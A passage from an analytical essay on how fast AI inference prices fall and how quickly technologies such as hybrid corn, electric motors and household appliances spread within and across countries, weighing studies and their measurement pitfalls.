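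Much of that cost came from OpenAI's system making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which took about 57 million tokens per puzzle. With six attempts, it scored 75.7% for $26. Gaining the last 12 percentage points made the result about 170 times more expensive.

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
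| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

The price of reaching the higher score fell about 390-fold in a year. By early 2026, it had fallen about 2,400-fold and was well below what people charged. At a rate of 13-fold per year, the price would have taken more than two and a half years to fall from $4,560 to $5.

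The starting price, and therefore the exact size of the fall, is uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview version, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize instead used the token price of another OpenAI model, and has revised its estimates twice. Its current figures use o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which predates the last revision, put the cost of the lower score at $200 per task, compared with the current estimate of $26. Gemini 3 Pro, which the same article covers, made that score about 400 times cheaper by the older estimate and 53 times cheaper by the current one.

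Initial costs were high again on a later, harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of a 99.9% score at about $19,000 for the whole test, while human participants earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The cost depended on the software that connected the model to the games. With a simpler version that did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored at most 62.7%, in a run that cost $26,000. With the same software and no extra reasoning, the run cost more, almost $50,000, and Astra scored 35.2%.

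### Subsidised prices

AI companies have raised huge sums from investors and can afford to sell at a loss. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, argued that prices may be falling partly because these companies subsidise their users, and that the curve would be flatter if it included their losses.

However, a subsidy that always covered the same share of costs would not change the rate of decline. If prices fell 13-fold a year without any technical progress, a company that began by charging the full cost would have to charge 1/13 of it after one year and 1/169 after two. Growing subsidies could explain part of the fall but hardly most of it.

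Open-weight models provide a more direct check, since the companies that host them have less reason to sell below cost. For science questions, the price fell almost as fast among these models as among all models, 4.6-fold against 5.3-fold per year. For mathematics, the gap was much larger, 4.7-fold against 11.7-fold, so shrinking profit margins or growing subsidies could explain more of the overall decline. The check is imperfect because hosting companies may also have generous investors, and their prices can leave out the cost of training the model, which its developer may never recover.

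The price cuts of summer 2026 show how hard it is to separate the effect of lower costs on prices from that of competition. OpenAI launched Luna on July 9 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% three weeks later. OpenAI attributes the cut to more efficient models and software. It reports that its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also reports that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

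Those two gains are far too small to explain an 80% cut, though OpenAI says others also contributed. Competition is another likely cause. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers switching to these models as their AI bills rose. Luna's running costs seem unlikely to have fallen by four fifths in three weeks, so either the first price included a large profit or the second included little or none. If the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond uses the reduced price, as seems likely for a September study, this one cut accounts for a factor of five.

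In August, OpenAI also lowered the price of Sol by 20% for input and a third for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this "promotional pricing" and guarantees it only until November 21. A researcher who treats such a price as the cost of running the model may record progress that is lost if the price goes back up.

### Benchmark scores and finished work

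A benchmark question ends when the model answers, but a company using AI for real work also pays for failed attempts, supporting software and people who check the result. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article therefore expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly.

Suppose an AI system does a job for $10, and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking it. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total cost falls from $30 to $20.77, a drop of only 31%. Making the AI free would then save only another $0.77. The cost of checking sets a floor on the total, as the cost of materials does for a solar panel, until better models need less checking or can do it themselves.

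Cheap models may also be worse substitutes for expensive ones than a single benchmark suggests. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured decline may not carry over to other work. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) show how uneven a small model can be:

| Test | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 92.3% |
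| GeneBench Pro (long genomics analyses) | 28.7% | 10.8% |
| MRCR (finding details in very long texts, 256,000–512,000 tokens) | 91.5% | 41.3% |

On science questions, Luna is almost as good as a model that cost five times as much at launch, but a biologist who needs a long genomics analysis would not consider them equivalent. The price of reaching a given GPQA score is therefore a good guide to the price of answering short, difficult questions, but a much weaker one to the price of replacing a particular employee.

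### The cost of the best performance

A customer who always buys the best model has not seen costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, even though the price per token generally fell. In their data, the total bill for running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. The newest models are larger and write more reasoning. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* similarly reports that on many tasks, reasoning models become more accurate the longer they think, so evaluators who want the highest score have to spend more.

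Some apparent technical progress comes from higher spending. Among good-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. Holding cost constant made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA records, but that is too few to draw a conclusion from.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the longest tasks AI agents carry out on their own may be possible well before they are economical. He calculated an hourly rate for agents by dividing the cost of a software task by the time a human engineer would need for it. At their most economical task lengths, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for an engineer. The rate rose steeply near the limit of what an agent could do. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks that take people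 an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Ord's evidence was limited because he read the costs off a published chart of a few models, and the chart may have overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so he had not measured how quickly the cost of their abilities later fell. It roughly estimated that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At the faster rate, if an AI system could first build a complex web application for $50,000, doing so would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

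The two trends are compatible. Suppose the best model costs three times as much to use each year, while the price of any level already reached falls tenfold:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance available | $100 | $300 | $900 |
| Year 0's best performance | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Year 1's best performance | not available | $300 | $30 |

After two years, the best AI available costs nine times as much as at the start, while a given level of performance costs a hundredth as much. Ord's point matters most for when AI can first do a job at a reasonable price. If AI costs 100 times as much as a human worker when it first succeeds at a job, employers would have to wait about two years for it to match the worker's cost if the price falls tenfold a year, or almost three years if it falls fivefold.

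### Whether the decline is a learning curve

All of these studies measure the decline against time, so they describe a generalized Moore's law and do not test Wright's law. To turn the result into a learning rate, an analyst would need a count of cumulative production, such as all the tokens that models have ever written. Sahal's formula, b = m/g, then gives very different answers depending on how fast that count grows:

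| Assumed yearly growth in cumulative tokens | Learning rate if price falls 13-fold per year |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 72% |
| 10-fold | 54% |
| 100-fold | 32% |

Only the last of these is within the usual range, and even that figure would not show that using AI makes it cheaper.

AI prices also fell differently from prices on an ordinary learning curve. Boeing's B-17 got cheaper while its basic design stayed the same, but Gundlach and colleagues found only one case up to November 2025 in which a company had changed the token price of an existing proprietary AI model. Almost all the decline among proprietary models came from new models that could do the same work for less. DNA sequencing is a closer comparison because laboratories switched to different machines, although AI companies replace their models every few months.

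Luna's price cut looks more like learning, because OpenAI found cheaper ways to run the same model. But the improvements OpenAI describes came from hundreds of deliberate experiments, which Kavlak and colleagues would have counted as research in their study of solar panels. Revenue from users may have helped pay for those experiments, so demand could lower prices indirectly even if nobody learns much from producing more tokens.

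Prices are falling for several reasons at once, which makes the trend harder to extrapolate. The investment firm a16z made this point in 2024, when it estimated that prices were falling about tenfold per year. It argued that personal computers had become cheaper largely because chips steadily improved, whereas language models were becoming cheaper because of several independent factors. Some of those factors may stop lowering prices. Epoch AI notes in its article that models below a certain size may be too small to act as capable agents, however well developers train them.

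Hardware can also become more expensive. Memory chips became scarce and their prices rose in 2026, partly because AI data centres were buying so many. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of running a model and its price doubled, that cost would rise by 20%. This would cancel about half a year of the usual improvement in chips, but only about six weeks of a fivefold yearly decline from all causes. More expensive memory would therefore slow the decline noticeably only if it lasted for years or if progress in algorithms also slowed.

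## Adoption speed within one country, from hybrid corn to home computers

A lower price lets more people afford a technology, but it doesn't fully determine how quickly they adopt it. Iowa farmers switched to hybrid corn much faster than Alabama farmers did, and American factories took more than 40 years to replace most of their steam power with electric motors. Economists have studied such cases to find out what affects the speed of adoption, and have tested the popular claim that households now adopt new products faster than they used to.

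### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially bred parent strains, and American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to hybrids' share of corn land in each state and in smaller districts, then compared the curves' starting dates, speeds and ceilings. He dated the start to the year hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn land. Differences in profit explained much of the variation in all three, a finding he presented to a wider audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

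The starting date depended mainly on seed producers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, partly because growing seasons differ. Companies went first to places with a lot of corn land, where they could sell more seed, and then to neighbouring areas, where entry cost less. Hybrids reached the 10% level in 1936 in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. Southern farmers started late largely because nobody had offered them good seed. Public experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began work on hybrids early, which helped the seed spread north faster than south.

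Hybrids spread faster where farmers stood to gain more. They raised yields by about 15% to 20% almost everywhere, but the same percentage is worth more on good land. A 20% gain is 10 extra bushels an acre where farmers normally harvest 50, and 4 where they harvest 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. Hybrids took four years to rise from 12% to 88% in areas where the speed parameter was 1, and eight years where it was 0.5. Griliches suggests that a large gain speeds up adoption partly because farmers need fewer trials to notice it.

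The share of corn land at which adoption levelled off followed the same pattern. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted almost nothing but hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids had levelled off at 30% to 60% of corn land, because yields there were so low and variable that the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated fields.

Sociologists had explained the adoption of hybrid corn by farmers' education, personality and social position. Griliches found that living standards did not explain the differences between states, but he admitted that the sociological explanation is hard to separate from one based on profit, since poor farmers in the United States mostly lived on poor corn land. However, farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt adopted slowly even though they were not especially poor, which favours the explanation based on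 profit.

Individual farmers also adopted gradually. Almost nobody planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers who had used hybrids rose well ahead of the share of corn land planted with them. If 60% of farmers try a new seed on a tenth of their land, adoption is 60% by first use and 6% by acreage.

### Machines in industry

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. All but one of the innovations required heavy new equipment. Stokey (2020), in the research review *Technology Diffusion*, reports that the time for half the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8 years. Many of the innovations took 20 years or more to reach nearly every firm.

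Mansfield explained the differences with an equation for the growth parameter of each logistic curve:

r = industry constant + 0.53 · P − effect of the investment needed

P measures profitability. It is the payback period that firms in the industry normally demanded, divided by the innovation's payback period. If firms want their money back within four years and a machine pays for itself in two, P is 2. With an industry constant of −0.57, one of the four Mansfield estimated, and an investment that is negligible relative to the firm's assets, r is 0.49 when P is 2. The innovation then takes nine years to spread from 10% to 90% of firms. When P is 3, it takes a little over four. Innovations that cost more relative to a firm's assets spread more slowly.

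The equation fits Mansfield's data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but its six coefficients are estimated from only twelve innovations. Leaving out tin cans, an unusual case, changes the estimates somewhat, although profit still speeds up adoption and cost still slows it.

Profit doesn't explain why firms adopt a new method gradually instead of all switching as soon as it pays. Stokey attributes the delay to a one-time cost of learning the method, which falls as others nearby adopt it. Suppose hybrid seed earns an extra $2 an acre each year, and learning to grow it costs a farmer $300 if no neighbour has tried it but $50 once most have. A farmer with 200 acres can recover the $300 in the first year. A farmer with 20 acres would need seven and a half years to recover $300, but only 15 months to recover $50. Large farms therefore switch first, and their experience lowers the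 learning cost enough to make switching worthwhile for small farms.

A falling price may have little effect if the old method is still cheap. American manufacturers introduced the tractor in 1910, and its quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, when hardly any farmers were buying one. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), whose work Stokey reviews, compared the full cost of tractors and horses, including labour. Wages were roughly constant until the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War. As wages rose, farmers bought tractors rapidly to save labour, even though tractor prices were no longer falling much.

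Buyers may also put off a purchase because they expect a lower price later. Suppose a home computer costs $2,000 today and will cost $1,400 next year. A household that values a year's use at $400 does better to wait and save $600, even if buying now would be better than never buying. A rapid fall in cost can therefore delay sales, particularly of products people can easily do without for another year.

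### Electric motors in factories

Factories took much longer to switch to electric motors, because owners had to change the whole building to get the full benefit. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

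Factories moved away from this system in three steps:

1. **Line-shaft drive.** From the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive.** Several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines, so workers could shut down one group without stopping the others.
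3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor and needed no shaft at all.

Unit drive brought the largest gains, most of which came from changes to factory buildings and layout rather than from energy savings. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy shafts. Owners could put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department while the rest kept running.

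Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give figures for the early years of the switch, and David and Wright for the later ones:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

A logistic curve through the 1904 and 1929 figures takes about 33 years to go from 10% to 90%, which is slow even compared with the machines Mansfield studied.

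David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $10 per unit of output to run. An electric one costs $7 to run, plus $5 per unit to pay for the new building and equipment. An owner whose steam factory is already paid for will keep it, because $10 is less than $12. Someone starting from nothing would also have to pay $5 per unit for a new steam factory, bringing its cost to $15, so they would choose electricity. The better technology then spreads only as fast as firms build new factories or wear out old ones.

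Around the time of the First World War, electricity from the grid became much cheaper in real terms as utilities built large central power stations. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to other prices in ten years. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start.

Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause, and industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. But higher wages and the assembly line affected many industries in the same years. David and Wright credit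 electrification and a new labour market together, so the figures don't show how much motors alone would have achieved.

Railways could run diesel locomotives on their existing tracks, pulling the same wagons, and diesels went from about 10% of American locomotives in 1945 to almost 90% in 1955. Even so, the whole process was slow. Stokey dates the invention to 1912 and the first American use to 1925, so diesels took 20 years to reach 10% of American locomotives.

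### The chart of household ownership

Much of the popular belief in faster adoption comes from one chart, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017). It plots dozens of products from 1860 to 2019, and the newer curves look steeper. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States*, which reuses some of the data, draws the usual conclusion that "Technology waves are getting faster."

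The curves don't all measure the same thing. The data come from more than a dozen sources, including economic histories, the Census Bureau and the Pew Research Center. Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)* defines the telephone and refrigerator series as shares of households, but the smartphone and tablet series as shares of adults. The automatic transmission series is a share of the cars manufacturers produced, which is a poor measure of how many people owned one. The podcast series counts anyone aged 12 or over who has ever listened to one, a much looser measure of adoption than car ownership.

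Comparisons based on the chart also often use different start and end points. DataHub compares the telephone's roughly 80 years from "early penetration to near-saturation" with the smartphone's decade to reach a majority. The World Economic Forum (2018) counts the telephone from its invention in 1876, which adds the years when hardly any network existed. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) gives 66 years for the telephone's rise from about 10% to 90%. On a logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 50% would take half that time, or about 33 years. The real telephone curve was less regular, because many households gave up their phones in the Depression. Still, with similar end points, the gap between telephone and smartphone shrinks from eightfold to roughly three- or fourfold.

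Ending the count at 100% distorts comparisons even more. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* times electricity, radio and refrigerators until they reached every home, but stops at 96% for mobile phones, 89% for computers and 88% for the internet. The last few households take a long time to adopt a technology. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 90% to 99% takes more than half as long as the rise from 10% to 90%.

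The table puts seven technologies on the same footing. The first four figures are Tech Brew's. The others adjust P2P Foundation's figures to the same thresholds, assuming a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%:

| Technology | Published figure | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10% to 90% in 74 years | 74 |
| Telephone | 10% to 90% in 66 years | 66 |
| Stove | 10% to 90% in 54 years | 54 |
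| Colour television | 10% to 90% in 19 years | 19 |
| Mobile phone | 10% to 96% in 25 years | about 20 |
| Internet | 10% to 88% in 23 years | about 24 |
| Computer | 20% to 89% in 24 years | about 30 |

Colour television spread far faster than the car or the telephone, but the mobile phone, the internet and the computer did not spread faster than colour television. The adjusted figures are rough. For instance, if mobile phone adoption rose quickly and then levelled off, it passed 90% earlier than the table implies. But an error of a few years wouldn't mean that each new technology spread faster than the last, because the computer took about ten years longer than colour television.

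The slowest products in the table needed the most new infrastructure. A telephone company had to run a wire to each home, and a telephone was of little use until enough other people had one. Cars needed paved roads and filling stations. A family that bought a colour television in the 1960s already had electricity and usually watched programmes on a black-and-white set. Comparing the telephone with colour television therefore mixes the time it took to build a network with the time people took to buy a device.

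Electrical appliances show a similar problem. Electric refrigerators are useful only in homes with electricity, so the ceiling on refrigerator ownership rose as utilities connected more homes. Suppose half of all homes have electricity and half of those have a refrigerator, so 25% of all homes have one. If the remaining homes then get electricity and buy refrigerators at the same rate, ownership doubles to 50%, even though homes with electricity are no more likely to have a refrigerator than before.

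### Statistical tests of acceleration

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, avoided many of these problems by using one kind of product and one definition of speed. The study covers 31 electrical household durables in the United States from 1923 to 1996 and measures how long each took to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated adoption ceiling.

A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took half as long, 6.9 years. Speed increased by about 2% a year, which is enough to matter to a manufacturer but much less dramatic than the drop from 66 years to 19 in the popular comparison. The times are shorter than most of those in the table above, partly because a product can reach 90% of a low ceiling while most homes still don't own it.

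Van den Bulte then looked for the cause. Three groups of factors explained almost all the differences in speed between products:

- **Economic conditions.** Households had more purchasing power in later decades, and unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle.
- **Population.** Demographic changes also affected how fast products spread.
- **The mix of products.** Later products differed in kind. For example, only late arrivals such as video recorders and personal computers came in several competing standards, and these spread faster than most.

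Once the analysis allowed for all three, no trend remained. Adoption did speed up, but these factors can explain it without any change in people's attitude to new things. The past acceleration is also no reason to expect more if incomes stop growing.

However, income is hard to separate from time, just as production is in a learning curve. Recessions help separate the two because they interrupt income growth. But with only 31 products, what looks like an effect of income could come from some other gradual change, such as better advertising or easier credit.

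Not all studies find an overall speed-up. Mansfield found that industrial innovations had tended to spread faster over time, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Some comparisons of home appliances have found no relationship between the year a product came out and how fast it spread. Critics have challenged the estimates behind those comparisons, and most later studies of consumer products report that newer ones spread faster.

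Errors can also go in the opposite direction, because newer products have shorter records, which makes their ceilings easier to underestimate. For example, a product that will eventually reach 80% of households, with a growth parameter of 0.3, takes almost 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. An analyst with early data might put the ceiling at 40% and time the rise from 4% to 36% of households, which takes only nine years. If this happens more often with recent products, adoption will seem to accelerate even when it doesn't. Van den Bulte reduced the risk by estimating the ceilings and speeds of all 31 products together.

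Van den Bulte found that products needing large investments in infrastructure, namely radio, black-and-white and colour television and the mobile phone, spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of households, which looks surprising given the history of the telephone. This may be partly because much of the slow construction happened before the 5% mark, so the measure leaves it out. Also, a single transmitter can serve every home within range on the day it opens, whereas a fixed-line telephone company has to connect its customers one at a time.

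## Adoption speed across countries over two centuries

Data on American households provide only a narrow test of whether adoption is speeding up, because new products reach a large, rich country early. In other countries, a technology may take decades to arrive, and people may use little of it even then. Economists therefore estimate both the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and how intensively people use it.

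Comparing how much two countries use a technology doesn't separate how late it arrived from how much it was used afterwards. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, which puts it 41 years behind. Electricity may have come late to Uruguay, or it may have come early and been used less.

### Separating arrival from use

An ordinary S-curve describes the share of people who have adopted a technology, which can't rise above 100%. It doesn't help much with most international statistics, because they count things like telephones, card payments or tonnes of steel, which can keep growing after everyone has adopted. Suppose half of all adults have a bank card and each make 10 payments a year with it. Later, 90% have one and each make 100 payments a year. The share of cardholders has not quite doubled, but payments per adult have risen 18-fold, from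 5 to 90.

The handbook chapter *Technology Diffusion: Measurement, Causes, and Consequences* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes a test of the logistic curve on 3,921 records, each covering one technology in one country. The curve fitted 53% of the records poorly, and in about half of those, the ceiling on adoption kept rising.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used a different curve. They noticed that a technology's growth looks much the same everywhere on a logarithmic scale, except that each country's curve sits further to the right or lower down. Without its adjustments for income and wages, their equation is:

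ln U(t) = a + g·t + k · ln(t − τ − D)

U(t) is how much of the technology a country uses in year t, and τ is the year of invention. The adoption lag, D, shifts a country's curve sideways, and the constant a, which reflects intensity of use, shifts it up or down. The trend g and the curvature k are the same for every country.

The last term can be used to estimate when a country adopted a technology. It adds about k/n to yearly growth n years after adoption. If k is 1, that is 10% a year after ten years and 2% after fifty. A country whose use is growing 10% a year faster than the common trend therefore adopted about ten years ago, regardless of how many telephones it has.

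The estimation has four steps:

1. Collect yearly figures for a technology in each country, such as the number of cars or the tonnage of steamships.
2. Fit the equation to the United States, which has the most reliable data, to find g and k.
3. Keep those two values and find the D and a that best fit each of the other countries.
4. Discard estimates that are very imprecise or that put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

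For steam and motor ships, the method in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft counts from an American steamboat patent of 1788 and dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It infers these dates from the shape of the curves rather than from records of the first ship, so anything that changes a curve's shape can distort them. The equation fits Japan badly, for instance, because the country lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War.

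### Shorter lags for newer technologies

The published study covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and puts the average adoption lag at 45 years. In the draft, which put the average at 47 years, only 1,278 of the 2,490 possible country-technology pairs had enough data, and 836 of those gave usable estimates. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

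For every decade later a technology was invented, countries took an average of 4.3 fewer years to adopt it after its invention. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so Comin and Hobijn conclude that adoption began to speed up long before computers or post-war globalisation.

Some regions caught up much faster than others. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later inventions about as fast as the rich countries did. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country, the telephone 10 years later, and the most recent technologies only one or two years later.

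Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies and 139 countries. Their average lag is 42 years. The table gives some of their estimates, with intensity converted from logarithms:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity in the average country (Western average = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
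| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The intensities are measured in terms of productivity and adjusted for each country's income, so an intensity of 50% doesn't mean half as many telephones.

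### Arrival converged, use diverged

Comin and Mestieri fitted separate trends in adoption lag for 17 Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and for the rest of the world. For a technology invented in 1820, the trends give a lag of 37 years in the West and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 42 years to about three.

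Intensity of use outside the West, however, fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983. An earlier version of the paper, by Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), illustrates both the shorter lags and the wider gap in intensity. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers lies only 11 years behind the American one. But the vertical gap between the curves is larger for computers, at 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, than for ships, at 0.9.

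The evidence that intensity of use diverged is weaker than the evidence that adoption lags converged. In an earlier study of 15 technologies, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2010) found only that intensity did not converge. The estimate for recent inventions also rests on their first years of use, because Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003, before most of the growth of mobile phones in poor countries.

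Comin and Mestieri use the two trends to explain why incomes diverged. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In a model of economic growth, their estimates produce a 2.95-fold increase in the income ratio, compared with an actual increase of 3.9-fold. They count this as 75% of the divergence. By that measure, even a model in which the ratio never changed would account for 26%, but on a logarithmic scale, where such a model would account for none, the share is still about 80%.

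In the model, the late arrival of technologies in poor countries accounts for half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking adoption lags helped poor countries catch up, but their lower intensity of use more than offset this. If intensity had not diverged, the income ratio between rich and poor countries would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

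Rich countries may use more technology because they are rich, so the main analysis assumes that demand for a technology rises 1% when income rises 1%. In the 2013 version, a more flexible assumption reduced the share explained from 80% to 67%, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the original assumption.

Intensity of use is harder to interpret because it includes every influence specific to one country and one technology, such as a tax on imported cars or a lack of roads. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why it diverged. They trace much of the income gap to differences in how much countries use technologies they already have, but a government would still have to find out what limits that use.

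### Mobile networks and clean energy

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They report that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

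The second number doesn't match their own results. The only technologies in the sample invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen years is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which works out at about 17.

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies at 44% of the intensity of advanced ones. They also report a figure of 53% for developing economies, but this appears to be an average over all the countries in the sample, including the advanced economies, which average 100% by definition.

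For technologies invented before 1990, developing economies fell further behind advanced economies in intensity of use with each later invention. For the three mobile networks, however, their intensity of use was 110%, 98% and 135% of the level in advanced economies. Fink and colleagues interpret this as a sign that digital technologies may narrow the gap.

However, the network figures count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed 100% of the population, so advanced economies had little room to stay ahead. Where the data count phones or users, intensity in the average country was only 43% for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. The 2G estimates come from just 23 of the 110 countries with data, because results for the other 87 failed the tests for plausibility and precision. There is good evidence that networks now reach poor countries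 quickly, but not yet that people there use them as much as people in advanced economies do.

Clean energy is an exception to the trend toward shorter lags. Solar power, which the paper dates to the silicon cell of 1954, has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telegraph's. Wind power, dated to 1978, has a lag of 23 years. The lag for electric cars is 37 years when counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but it would be more than a century if counted from around 1900, when companies were already selling them.

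### How much of the acceleration is real

A technology invented recently can only have a short lag so far. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they require more than ten yearly figures, so a country had to have the internet by about 1993 to be included. Since they date the internet to 1983, no country could have a lag of more than about ten years. Comin and Mestieri draw on the same collection of data, and their estimates for recent technologies lie just below these limits:

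| Technology | Longest lag the data could show (years) | Average lag | Lag that 90% of countries stay within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 205 | 110 | 180 |
| Telephone | 117 | 49 | 92 |
| Passenger aviation | 90 | 26 | 52 |
| Mobile phones | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Personal computers | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Internet | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Such a limit can make adoption appear to accelerate even if its speed hasn't changed. Suppose countries always adopt new technologies at an even pace over 80 years, so the average lag is 40 years. A researcher who can see only the first 20 years of a recent technology will find an average lag of 10 years, because the three quarters of countries that have not yet adopted it are missing from the data. Statisticians call this right truncation. Van den Bulte and Iyengar (2011) showed in *Tricked by Truncation* that it also distorts studies of individual buyers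 by making adoption seem contagious when it isn't.

The selection of technologies adds to the problem. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in their source because these had data for many rich and poor countries, and they assume that the 25 are representative. A slow technology from 1788 has had two centuries to reach enough countries to be included, while an equally slow one from 1960 would not have reached enough by 2003. Solar power, for example, was not among the 25, and Fink and colleagues found that it had a very long lag when they added it.

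The year the data begin can affect estimated adoption lags as much as the year they end. For tractors and fertiliser, the WIPO paper's lags cluster at 69 and 51 years, which both put adoption in 1961, the year the United Nations' farm statistics begin. The median lag for electric cars likewise puts adoption in 2010, the first year of data. These lags probably reflect when the statistics began rather than when countries adopted the technology.

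Comin and Mestieri checked their results in seven ways, including letting the curvature differ between countries and leaving out years when a technology was becoming obsolete. The trends held, but none of the checks added the countries that had not yet adopted a technology. Their published figures still allow three rough tests.

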